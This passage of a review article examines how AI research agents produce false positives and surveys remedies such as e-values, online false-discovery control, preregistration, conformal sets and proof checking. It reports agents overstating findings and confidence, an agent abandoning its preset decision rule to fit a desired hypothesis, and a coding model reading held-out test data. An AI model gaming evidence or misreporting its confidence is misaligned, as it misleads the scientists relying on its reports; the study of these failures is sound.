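In the last column, one predictor explains 1 per cent of the variance in returns. Terra found more of these effects than the regression test did, but any test finds more if it accepts weaker evidence. Liu therefore loosened the regression test until its false-positive rate matched each agent's. Measured on fresh simulations, the three commercial agents' detection rates were 3 to 10 percentage points lower than the test's. Measured on the datasets the agents had analysed, their rates ranged from 1 point lower to 11 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. The open-weight model,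 Qwen3-32B, was clearly worse than the test by both measures. The design favoured the regression test, because the only real effects were linear and an agent gained nothing from building a more complex model.

When the same agent analysed the same dataset twice, the two verdicts disagreed 12 per cent of the time for Opus, 15 per cent for Sol and 20 per cent for Terra.

### Naming a significance level

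Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5 per cent level after accounting for every analysis they had tried. For comparison, Liu reran Sol and Terra without the sentence, so their figures differ slightly from those above.

| Agent | False positives without the sentence | False positives with it | Detection without the sentence | Detection with it |
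|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Some loss of detection is unavoidable, but Sol and Terra lost more than necessary. A regression test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent detects about 25 per cent of these effects. Opus did about as well as a regression test with the same false-positive rate as Opus, which detects about 39 per cent.

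Suppose a laboratory asks Opus to search 1,000 datasets, of which 100 contain an effect of this size. Without the sentence, Opus would report about 306 false effects and 74 real ones, so 81 per cent of its findings would be wrong. With the sentence, it would report about 27 false effects and 45 real ones, so 38 per cent would be wrong. The sentence provides no formal guarantee, because each agent still decides how to account for the analyses it tried. With 110 datasets, Liu could not rule out a false-positive rate of up to 8 per cent for Opus.

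### The wording of the task and the agents' stated confidence

In a separate experiment on 160 datasets, some with a real signal and some without, Liu gave the commercial agents three versions of the instructions. One was neutral, one added that earlier research indicated a real signal, and one added that forecasting was very unlikely to work. The table shows how often each agent reported success.

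| Agent | Sceptical sentence | Neutral | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The optimistic sentence raised the rate even on datasets without any signal, so an agent's false-positive rate depends on how the user describes the problem. When the data are ambiguous, a careful analyst would also give some weight to earlier research. One flaw in this experiment was that its simulated returns contained repeated sequences, which some of Terra's models used to forecast. Even when Liu counted all those runs in the way least favourable to the finding, Terra's rates under the optimistic and sceptical sentences differed by 42 points.

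The agents also stated a probability that their model would beat the historical average. After positive verdicts in the main experiment, Opus stated an average probability of 59 per cent, and its model won in 41 per cent of cases. The figures were 69 and 48 per cent for Sol, 66 and 35 for Terra, and 54 and 8 for Qwen3-32B, so all four agents were overconfident.

Recalibration could correct the average stated probability, but the probabilities would still add little information to the verdicts. In all 3,990 runs of the commercial agents without the 5 per cent sentence, the verdict was positive exactly when the stated probability was at least one half. Adding the probability to the verdict when forecasting which models would win improved the Brier score by at most 0.005. A scientist therefore cannot use the stated probability to choose the more reliable of two positive verdicts.

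### Searching on the data that serve as evidence

An agent often improves its analysis by looking at the results and trying again. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured how this affects false positives. They built randomized experiments from real databases, such as records of Amazon customers, and assigned a treatment that had no effect. Eleven language models each analysed 240 experiments, with ten rounds per experiment to change which facts about the customers' history they adjusted for. They saw the estimated effect and p-value after every round.

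The reported 95 per cent intervals excluded zero in 11.1 per cent of experiments, about twice the expected 5 per cent. Intervals from the models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, excluded zero in 7.5 per cent, so the search over analyses explains only part of the excess.

He and colleagues propose a rule called Lock Before Reveal. The agent receives the data in batches and must fix its analysis of each batch before it sees that batch's outcomes. It may then use those outcomes to improve its analysis of later batches. With this rule the false-positive rate was 6.8 per cent, about the same as with no search. The rate rose again, to between 8.8 and 12.1 per cent, when they instead reanalysed the complete data with every program the models had proposed under the rule and reported the most significant result.

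The rule works because randomization cancels the model's errors. Each person in the experiment gets a score,

$$\psi = \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0 + \frac{A\,(Y-\hat\mu_1)}{e} - \frac{(1-A)(Y-\hat\mu_0)}{1-e},$$

where μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the model's predictions with and without treatment, Y is the observed outcome, A is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, and e is the known probability of treatment. Suppose a person's outcome would be 5 with treatment and 4 without, so the true effect is 1, and the model predicts 4.5 and 4.2. If a coin toss assigns the treatment, the score is 1.3 when the person gets it and 0.7 when they do not. The average is exactly 1, although the model predicted an effect of only 0.3. This holds for any model, provided that the agent fixed it before it could know the result of the toss.

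He and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased however the agent searches, and that the intervals are valid in large samples. Better predictions bring the two possible scores closer together, which narrows the interval. In tests with a real effect, the intervals were 13 to 17 per cent narrower than without adjustment. The usual safe alternative, reserving some of the data for the search, gave intervals 2 to 7 per cent wider than no adjustment because it left less data for the estimate. The proof requires randomized treatment with known probabilities, so it does not cover observational data.

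### Instructions to favour a hypothesis

A user may also want a particular answer. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Each agent analysed the data 20 times under each of three instructions. The table shows how many runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

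| Instruction | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| "You believe that immigration strongly reduces support" (paraphrased) | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Stating a belief had little effect on either agent. The explicit instruction to select favourable results changed Claude Code's verdict in most runs but hardly changed its estimates. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19 to 26 per cent.

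The change came from how Claude Code turned its estimates into a conclusion, so checking the estimates alone would not have revealed it. Under the neutral instruction, 10 of its 20 conclusions cited a decision rule it had written in advance, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. Under the instruction to select, only 2 did. One run declared support because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction, and another counted a p-value of 0.10 as support.

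These results differ from Liu's, where one sentence changed many verdicts. Liu's sentence described earlier evidence, while the one here described the analyst's opinion. Liu's datasets also often contained a weak signal or a misleading predictor, so the right verdict was less clear.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents opposite goals on the same American health survey. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no association. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first agent estimated that the depression score falls by 0.045 points for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (95 per cent interval 0.023 to 0.068). For the same increase, the second found a change of almost exactly zero, but its interval runs from a fall of 0.050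 to a rise of 0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first, so the results conflict much less than the agents' opposite conclusions suggest.

### Combining experiments with e-values

An agent can test a hypothesis in several ways and stop once the evidence looks strong enough. E-values allow this, whereas an agent that keeps computing ordinary p-values will eventually get a small one by chance. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one pound and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to profit and has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching ten pounds.

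Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER on this idea. It tests a broad hypothesis through a series of narrower ones:

1. A language model proposes a sub-hypothesis that the data can test. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data tables, but not their contents.
2. A second model judges whether the sub-hypothesis is relevant enough to the main one, and rejects it if not.
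3. An agent writes and runs the analysis, which gives a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen false-positive rate, it accepts the main hypothesis. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a limit.

The conversion is

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

With κ = 0.5, the e-value is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5 and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. If the null hypothesis is true and p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected e-value is exactly 1. If this holds in every round regardless of earlier results, the product of the e-values has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the agent stops. Because the product is never negative, the probability that it reaches 1/α is then at most α, which proves the guarantee.

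Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling molecule. With α = 0.1, the product must reach 10.

| Round | Experiment | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does the activity of ZAP70 correlate with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
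| 3 | Do inherited variants that affect ZAP70 also affect the pathway? | failed | – | – |
| 4 | Are rare variants of ZAP70 associated with immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 61.5 |

Huang and colleagues report a final product of 30.78, half of the 61.5 calculated from the three p-values. The difference is consistent with a failed third experiment being counted as a p-value of 1, which contributes a factor of 0.5, but their description of the method leaves failed experiments out. Both products exceed 10, so the conclusion is the same.

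The choice can matter in other cases, such as when an agent tends to abandon experiments that are going badly. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the agent, as a result, never reports a p-value above 0.5. If the system ignores the abandoned experiments, the expected factor per round is 0.5 + √0.5 = 1.21 instead of 1. Over five rounds the expected product could reach 2.6, and the proof would guarantee only a false-positive rate of at most 26 per cent. Counting each abandoned experiment as a p-value of 1 keeps the expected factor below 1.

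Because the test allows stopping at any time, a single experiment needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach the threshold of 10 by itself, whereas an ordinary test at the same level needs only 0.1. Three experiments with p-values of 0.04 also reach the threshold, because each contributes a factor of 2.5 and their product is 15.6.

In tests with a target false-positive rate of 10 per cent, POPPER's rate was 10.3 per cent on hypotheses from published research in several fields, and 8.2 and 8.5 per cent on two sets of hypotheses about immune genes. It detected 58 to 64 per cent of the true hypotheses. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values that does not account for stopping early, gave false-positive rates of 17 to 31 per cent. These tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78 per cent of the false hypotheses in one set.

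### Assumptions that rest on the agent's judgement

The language model's quality does not appear in POPPER's theorem, but it made a large difference because the model has to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

**Implication.** If the main null hypothesis is true, every null sub-hypothesis must also be true. The second ZAP70 experiment could violate this requirement. Even if ZAP70 had no influence on interleukin-2, its activity could correlate with that of the pathway's genes, because T cells use all of them and some tissues contain more T cells than others. The p-value could then be tiny, and a p-value of 0.001 gives an e-value of 15.8, enough to accept the false main hypothesis in one round.

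POPPER relies on its relevance checker to catch such cases. When Huang and colleagues removed the checker, the false-positive rates rose to 13, 34 and 30 per cent. The checker's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings. It rated about 85 per cent of the proposed tests as strongly relevant, compared with 77 per cent for the human raters. In 17 per cent of the 128 failed runs the researchers examined, a sub-hypothesis did not follow from the main one.

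The measured false-positive rates probably understate this problem, because Huang and colleagues created their false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data tables. Shuffling destroys every association, including misleading ones that remain in real data, such as the T-cell correlation.

**Data unseen in training.** The theorem assumes that the agents were not trained on the data they test. POPPER hides the contents of the tables from the model that designs the experiments, but that model's training data may include papers reporting which genes gave significant results in the same public databases. The model could then propose tests that those papers show will succeed. Tests on shuffled data cannot detect this, because the published results no longer hold after shuffling.

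Each p-value must come from a test whose assumptions hold. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis tests from economics, biology and medicine, in which the agent must choose the method itself. Many of the datasets contain traps, such as outliers or observations that are not independent. In one task on cancer genetics, GPT-5.4 noticed several outliers but still fitted a straight line and found a highly significant association. A rank-based test, which is much less sensitive to outliers, found no significant association. Miao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on simulated problems with known answers. Its success rate was 21 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Such training makes valid p-values more common but does not guarantee them.

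A laboratory with records of past runs can instead use them to calibrate a monitor. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to score each step of an agent's work. From past runs with known outcomes, it estimates how much more likely a series of scores is in a run that fails than in one that succeeds, and it stops a run if this ratio passes a threshold. If the probabilities were exact, the ratio would be an e-value at every step and 1/α would be a valid threshold, where α is the accepted rate of stopping good runs. Because they are only estimates, the method sets the threshold on held-out runs, much as conformal prediction does. It needs at least 29 successful past runs to be 95 per cent confident of stopping at most 10 per cent of good runs. A scientist who worries more about accepting bad work than about stopping good work can swap the roles of success and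 failure.

### An error budget for many hypotheses

POPPER limits the false-positive rate for each hypothesis separately. As Huang and colleagues point out, if every hypothesis an agent proposes is false, then every discovery it reports is false. Limiting the share of false findings requires controlling the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it but needs all the p-values at once, and an agent tests its hypotheses one after another.

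Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses an online method called LORD, which sets a threshold for each new test from the results so far. For a target rate α, the threshold for test t is

$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j < t} \gamma_{t-\tau_j}.$$

W₀ is the initial budget, τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the times of earlier discoveries, and the γ values are a fixed sequence of shares that shrink over time and add up to at most 1. Each test uses part of the budget, and each discovery adds to it.

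Suppose α is 0.05 and W₀ is 0.005. The first three shares are 0.0535, 0.0116 and 0.0099.

1. The first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005 = 0.00027. A p-value of 0.00009 passes, so the agent reports a discovery.
2. The second threshold rises to 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.045 × 0.0535 = 0.0025. A p-value of 0.048 fails, although it would pass an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level.
3. The third threshold falls to 0.0006, because the discovery is now two steps back. A p-value of 0.00001 still passes, and the next threshold rises again.

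Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10 per cent were true. Testing each at the 5 per cent level gave a false discovery rate of 41 per cent. LORD reduced this to 1.1 per cent, but the share of true hypotheses detected fell from 64 to 29 per cent. A laboratory testing these hypotheses would get about 58 real findings and hardly any false ones, instead of 128 real and 90 false. The false discovery rate under LORD was well below the 5 per cent target, so the procedure was stricter here than it had to be.

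Sargsyan also proved the method's guarantees in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. For the version that the system runs, the theorem bounds the expected number of false findings by α times the expected number of findings, where a run with no findings counts as having one. The proof for the usual false discovery rate covers only thresholds that do not depend on earlier discoveries. For LORD's adaptive thresholds, Sargsyan relies on a published proof by the method's inventors, Javanmard and Montanari. A second machine-checked proof shows that rounding errors do not make the method exceed its budget in the configurations that Sargsyan used.

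The software enforces most of the theorem's conditions. An agent cannot run a test without updating the budget, and each hypothesis gets its own portion of the held-out data, so one result cannot influence the next. Splitting the data this way requires a lot of it, since 100 hypotheses would each get only a hundredth.

Sargsyan tested whether agents would keep training and held-out data separate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs under a prompt that rewarded only accuracy and told it to load any test data it could find. All the working programs read the held-out file. When Sargsyan ran the same programs in an environment without the file, none could read it. This protection is a separate component that the main system does not yet use.

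The remaining condition, that the p-values are valid, is an assumption. Sargsyan compared two tests at the 5 per cent level on equally good models. A permutation test gave false positives 4.9 per cent of the time, while a common t-test gave them 37 per cent of the time because it treats results from overlapping portions of the data as independent. On a small wine dataset, the t-test produced three discoveries that passed even LORD's strict thresholds, and the permutation test produced none. The system would also not detect an agent's choice of a weak baseline, which would make any new method look better.

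### Preregistration and attempts at refutation

Scientists often guard against selective analysis by preregistration, publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data. Preregistration provides little protection when a language model produces the data, for example by classifying texts, because a researcher can try many prompts before registering one that gives the desired result.

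Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers preregister their analysis and commit to running it on the first suitable model that a company releases afterward. They tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on two tasks in which the claimed effect did not exist. In one, the models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. In the other, they judged from food diaries which of two days had fewer calories. When a combination produced a false effect with one model, it did not do so with the next in 73.9 per cent of cases in the first task and 72.7 per cent in the second. The researchers also preregistered their own study, in which 6 of the 7 combinations that had produced a false effect with the previous model did not do so with the first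 new one.

Much of the 72.7 per cent figure for the food diaries could be due to chance. A model was counted as finding a false effect if it chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, when the true share was about half. A model that answered at random would reach this threshold 31 per cent of the time, so a second random model would miss it 69 per cent of the time. The protocol also helps only if the false result comes from a quirk of the model. If the dataset contains a misleading pattern, the next model will probably find it too.

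Fa and Culjak want every claim that an agent draws from existing data to come with the best available attempt to refute it, because an agent can search for flaws as easily as it can produce results. Journals could require a package that reruns the analysis, and reviewers could use their own agents to try to break the main claim. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER as evidence that such tests are feasible, but object that it only reanalyses existing databases. In one case, POPPER wrongly accepted that the gene RAB39A regulates interleukin-2 because of a result from neutrophils, white blood cells that may not produce interleukin-2. Fa and Culjak argue that only new experiments can settle such questions, and that until then the agent's output is a hypothesis. They do not measure how often an agent's attempt at refutation finds a real flaw, so it is unclear how much support a claim gains by surviving one.

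Liu proposes letting the agent search for a forecasting model but not judge it. Instead, a test that the researcher chose in advance evaluates the model on data the agent never saw. When Liu applied such a test to the agents' models, it gave false positives in at most 5 per cent of the datasets without an effect and detected 25 to 28 per cent of the real effects for the commercial agents. When the agents judged for themselves under the 5 per cent instruction, Sol detected only 6 per cent, Terra 15 per cent and Opus 45 per cent. The outside test is valid only if the withheld data are independent of the data used in the search. In the simulated returns with repeated sequences, the same sequences appeared in both periods, so a model could pass by exploiting them.

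## Whether scientific conclusions need formal guarantees

Liu proposes that an AI agent do the searching and that its results be judged by a statistical test the researcher chose in advance. Researchers disagree about how many scientific conclusions need this kind of protection. Some want a theorem to support any claim that relies on a model, while others accept a good record in tests. Still others think that error rates are not enough, because an estimate must also suit the question it answers or agree with established theory.

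### Rules that strangers can check

An engineer can work out a thermometer's likely error from its construction, but nobody can do this for a network with millions of weights. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) argues that when a network's output is itself the finding, most disciplines demand more than past accuracy on held-out data. Duede knows of no established reason to trust such outputs that doesn't rely on the network's logic or its past accuracy. Prediction-powered inference comes close to providing one for population estimates, because its intervals rest on a random sample of labels and so hold for any network.

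Readers have also relied on the accountability of the people behind a claim. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* that an AI system has nothing to lose by fabricating data, whereas a scientist who does so risks their career. They cite an analysis that found more than 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

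A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand does not depend on trusting the author. Recht, the critic of conformal prediction, makes this case for statistical tests. Recht (2025), in *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, uses the term "ex ante policy" for rules that people fix before they collect any data. In a trial with n people, for example, the rule could be to approve a treatment if

$$R \ge \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}},$$

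where R is the correlation between receiving the treatment and recovering, and t is the agreed standard of evidence. If the treatment does nothing, random assignment typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n in size.

With 400 people and t = 1.96, the threshold is 0.098. Suppose that 200 people get the treatment and 100 of the other 200 recover. If 120 of the treated people recover, the correlation is 0.1005 and the treatment passes, but if only 119 recover, it is 0.095 and the treatment fails. The cut-off is a convention, but anyone can check whether a company met it, or propose another if they find it too lenient.

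American regulators and drug companies have interpreted the law as requiring two trials that are significant at the 5 per cent level. A useless drug shows a significant benefit in about one such trial in 40, and in two consecutive trials about once in 1,600. If a company could run ten trials and submit only the best two, its useless drug would pass 2.5 per cent of the time, about forty times as often. The rule therefore guarantees the lower error rate only if it accounts for every trial the company ran, just as a test of an agent's finding must account for every analysis the agent tried.

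Recht does not think that such rules establish scientific truth. In his view, theorems cover the procedure but not the later step from data to a conclusion about nature, which scientists take by judgement. He sees tests mainly as a way to restrain people who have an interest in the result, such as companies that want to sell a drug and academics who want to publish. By this reasoning, an AI agent that reports effects in up to 44 per cent of datasets that contain none also needs a rule, although it has no such interest.

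Methods with formal guarantees also improve on simple counting when labels are scarce. With 50 held-out errors and a target of 98 per cent, the conformal rule covers 98.0 per cent of new cases on average. The uncorrected counting rule that Cherian examines covers 96.1 per cent, so its intervals miss nearly twice as often as intended. With 5,000 held-out errors, the two rules differ by only 0.02 percentage points.

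### Predictions that only suggest what to test

Duede's main argument is that many scientific uses of neural networks need no justification of the network. Philosophers of science separate the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. A dream can suggest a hypothesis without anyone having to show that the dream was reliable. Duede argues that opaque networks can suggest hypotheses in the same way, and gives two examples.

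The first comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric properties of a knot and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent by chance. They then measured which inputs affected the predictions most and found three. From these they constructed a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured a relation between slope and signature. Specially constructed knots violated the first version, so they refined it into a theorem: there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K (a large class of knots),

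$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

Here σ is the signature, and vol and inj measure the volume and narrowness of the space around the knot. The proof does not depend on the network, so it would be equally sound if the network had been right 30 per cent of the time.

In the second example, a network trained on past earthquakes predicted where aftershocks would occur with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the best existing theory. Researchers compared the network's maps with maps of known physical quantities and found that three quantities missing from the theory explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. In Duede's account, the improved theory is justified on its own merits, because it is consistent with physical principles and predicts better than the old one.

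The claim about knots is more secure than the theory of aftershocks because a proof settles it, while the theory has to pass further tests on data. The researchers chose the three quantities by searching through many, so only earthquakes not used in the search can provide an independent test.

Duede's argument also does not cover every use of a network. Duede gives protein-structure prediction as a case where the outputs are the findings. The same prediction can be a finding in one study and a starting point in another. A crystallographer who starts from an AlphaFold structure will compare it with measured data, but a biologist who counts disordered residues in a million AlphaFold structures will not.

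A later test also covers only the candidates that reach it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 molecules are active and that a shortlist of 100 contains 40 of them. By testing the shortlist, the laboratory discovers the 60 inactive molecules on it but not the 10 active ones left off. If missed candidates matter, as they would in a search for the only drug against a rare disease, the chemist also has to test a random sample of the rejected molecules.

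### Decisions that can be corrected

Recht makes a similar argument about decisions. In a passage that Hullman quotes, he writes, "What matters is whether you can do something when your predictions are wrong." He argues that point predictions lead to nearly optimal decisions if a user has several chances to correct a mistake.

Suppose a chemist has three possible routes to a molecule, exactly one of which works, and the probabilities that each works are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Trying them in that order takes 1.5 attempts on average. An overconfident model that assigns 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 ranks the routes in the same order, so correcting its overconfidence would not reduce the average number of attempts, and neither would adding an interval or a prediction set.

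The argument depends on mistakes doing little harm. Suppose a patient has either a common illness or a rare one, and treating the wrong one first delays the right treatment by a week. The delay causes 1 unit of harm if the patient has the common illness and 100 units if they have the rare one. If the rare illness has a probability of 10 per cent, treating the common one first causes 10 units of harm on average, and treating the rare one first causes 0.9. The doctor should treat the rare illness first whenever its probability is above about 1 per cent. A model that names only the most likely illness would lead the doctor to the wrong choice, even though the doctor could correct it a week later.

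Hullman replies that a doctor who can revise a treatment later still has to make a decision now. She also finds it hard to argue that some measure of uncertainty adds nothing for systems that act without a human. One approach for such systems, *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), calibrates the decisions directly, without building prediction sets.

In a comment on Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts the argument for long series of small decisions, where the user can go by expected value, but thinks uncertainty matters much more when there is one big decision and little chance to adapt. He also asks what counts as a point prediction. If a model gives a 60 per cent probability that someone will vote for a candidate, the point prediction could be 0.6 or yes, and rounding to yes loses information. His other example is a forecast that a candidate will get 49 per cent of the vote,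 with a standard deviation of 3 points. The point prediction is that the candidate will lose, but assuming a normal distribution, the candidate has a 37 per cent chance of winning.

Gelman adds that decisions about several outcomes at once raise further difficulties. Suppose a laboratory can test only five candidates, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent if their outcomes are independent, but 50 per cent if all five depend on the same untested idea about the target. The laboratory could not tell which situation it is in from either five point predictions or five calibrated probabilities.

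### Uncertainty computed for something else

Trivedi and Nord accept neither a theorem nor a good test record as sufficient. They ask three things of an uncertainty estimate in science:

- **A formal guarantee.** Some theoretical result explains why the estimate could be valid, and under which assumptions.
- **Empirical reliability.** The estimate behaves as expected on held-out data or on simulations with known answers.
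- **Correspondence with the domain.** The estimate respects what scientists know about the system, such as conservation laws, causal relations and the limits of the instruments.

An estimate can meet two of these and fail the other. A conformal interval for the concentration of a chemical might be 2 ± 5 units. It can have the right coverage in theory and in tests, but it includes negative concentrations, which are impossible. A chemist can cut the interval off at zero without losing coverage. Trivedi and Nord give an example from astronomy, in which conformal intervals around predictions from the light of galaxies had a coverage guarantee but ignored the known relations between a galaxy's stars, its dust and its rate of star formation.

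They also warn against "construct drift", their term for computing uncertainty about one thing and using it to support a claim about another. For the first section's 25 measurements, which have an average of 10 and a known standard deviation of 2, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true mean is 10 ± 0.8, and the 95 per cent prediction interval for the next measurement is 10 ± 4.0. Both are correct, but a scientist who uses the confidence interval to forecast the next measurement will be right only 30 per cent of the time.

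In scientific machine learning, it is harder to notice when one kind of uncertainty is substituted for another. Physicists distinguish statistical errors, which come from limited data, from systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument. Machine-learning researchers distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Trivedi and Nord point out that the two pairs do not match. The spread of a Bayesian network's predictions describes uncertainty about the network's weights, so a physicist who reports it as the uncertainty about nature leaves out errors from the instrument. Similarly, prediction intervals for battery lifetime may be well calibrated on old test data but not account for changes in how people use the batteries.

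A dispute about new materials involves the same kind of substitution. Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals that its system GNoME had predicted to be stable. Thais and colleagues cite a critique by materials scientists who found that the crystals were largely neither new nor useful, and that most could not be made. A perfect guarantee on the calculated energies would not have answered these objections, which concern other properties.

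The criterion of fitting the domain also has weaknesses. Outsiders can check coverage, but there is no agreed measure of how well an estimate respects a system's structure, so the specialists whose claim is in question have to judge it themselves. Taken literally, the three requirements would also rule out AI weather ensembles, which have been checked daily for years but have no formal guarantee.

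Trivedi and Nord's practical advice is easier to follow. They want scientists to state what they are estimating, which decision the estimate serves, which kind of uncertainty they report and what justifies it. For a pool of new crystals, scientists could state that they are estimating the share that is stable, to decide how many syntheses to budget for, and that they report a 95 per cent confidence interval, justified by a random sample of the pool. Readers could then see that the interval does not apply to a different pool or to any single crystal.

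### Checking claims against theory

Coverage and false discovery rates measure how often a procedure errs, but not whether a particular formula is consistent with known physics. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that AI systems should check their hypotheses against background theory by logical deduction, as well as against data. AI systems can produce well-fitting formulas much faster than experts can examine them, and many of these formulas may merely interpolate noise.

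Kepler's third law shows what deduction can add. A program that looks for formulas in data on the planets could find that a planet's period P depends on its distance a from the Sun and on the Sun's mass M:

$$P = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{a^3}{GM}},$$

where G is the gravitational constant. For Jupiter, the heaviest planet, this formula is wrong by only 0.05 per cent, so ordinary data would hardly reveal a problem. But Newton's theory gives M + m in place of M, where m is the planet's mass. For two stars of equal mass, the fitted formula gives a period that is 41 per cent too long. A failed derivation would show the mistake before anyone applied the formula to stars, whereas a calibration set made up of planets would not.

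Cornelio and colleagues describe two systems that use such deduction. AI-Descartes generates formulas from data and then uses a theorem prover to check whether they follow from known theory. AI-Hilbert uses the theory during the search, so it considers only formulas consistent with both data and theory. Both systems are limited to particular kinds of problems in the physical sciences.

Agreement with theory can also mislead. Cornelio and colleagues recount that in 1924 the astronomer Walter Adams claimed to have confirmed the redshift predicted by general relativity. Both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were flawed, and critics used the episode against Einstein's theory for decades, until later experiments corrected the mistake. A strict check can also reject a real discovery. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, so a program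 that discarded every formula it could not derive from that theory would have discarded the correct formula for Mercury.

A failed derivation is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it refutes a claim only if the theory is secure for the case in question. Much of biology has no theory from which to derive a gene's effect. Ryan Cory-Wright, although he co-wrote the paper by Cornelio and colleagues, similarly concedes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that no single framework can verify every scientific claim. He writes that verification may require mathematics in physics, laboratory tests in biology and clinical trials in medicine.

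### What a proof checker settles

Deduction can settle a mathematical claim completely, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof written in its formal language. AI systems can also learn from these checks. Cornelio and colleagues cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which trained on a million problems translated into Lean and achieved a silver medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad for school students.

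When Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to trust the AI system that found it or estimate how often that system errs. The proof is just as valid if the system produced a thousand wrong ones first. The meaning of a p-value, however, depends on how many analyses were run.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematicians meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose someone wrote "at most 2" in the formal version and forgot to require that the two primes be different. Every prime paired with itself would then count, and the formal statement would follow from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept that proof, although it does not prove the conjecture. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions to check that they are right, but these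 are usually much shorter than the proof.

Cornelio and colleagues see two obstacles to the same approach in the natural sciences. Scientists have no shared set of axioms, and quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity contradict each other. Translating an informal claim into formal language can also introduce errors that only a human reader will catch. Sargsyan's system for AI research agents has the same limitation. Lean confirmed the theorem about false findings, but the theorem assumes valid p-values, and a badly chosen t-test produced invalid ones.

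### Whether people decide better with guaranteed sets

A correct guarantee may still not help the person who uses it. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomized trial on this question. Members of the public did one of three tasks with no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. The researchers measured how often the top three answers missed the truth and calibrated the conformal sets to the same error rate. Participants with either kind of set also saw its coverage. The table shows how the model did on the test data.

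| Task | Top answer correct | Top three contain the answer | Conformal set contains the answer | Average size of conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
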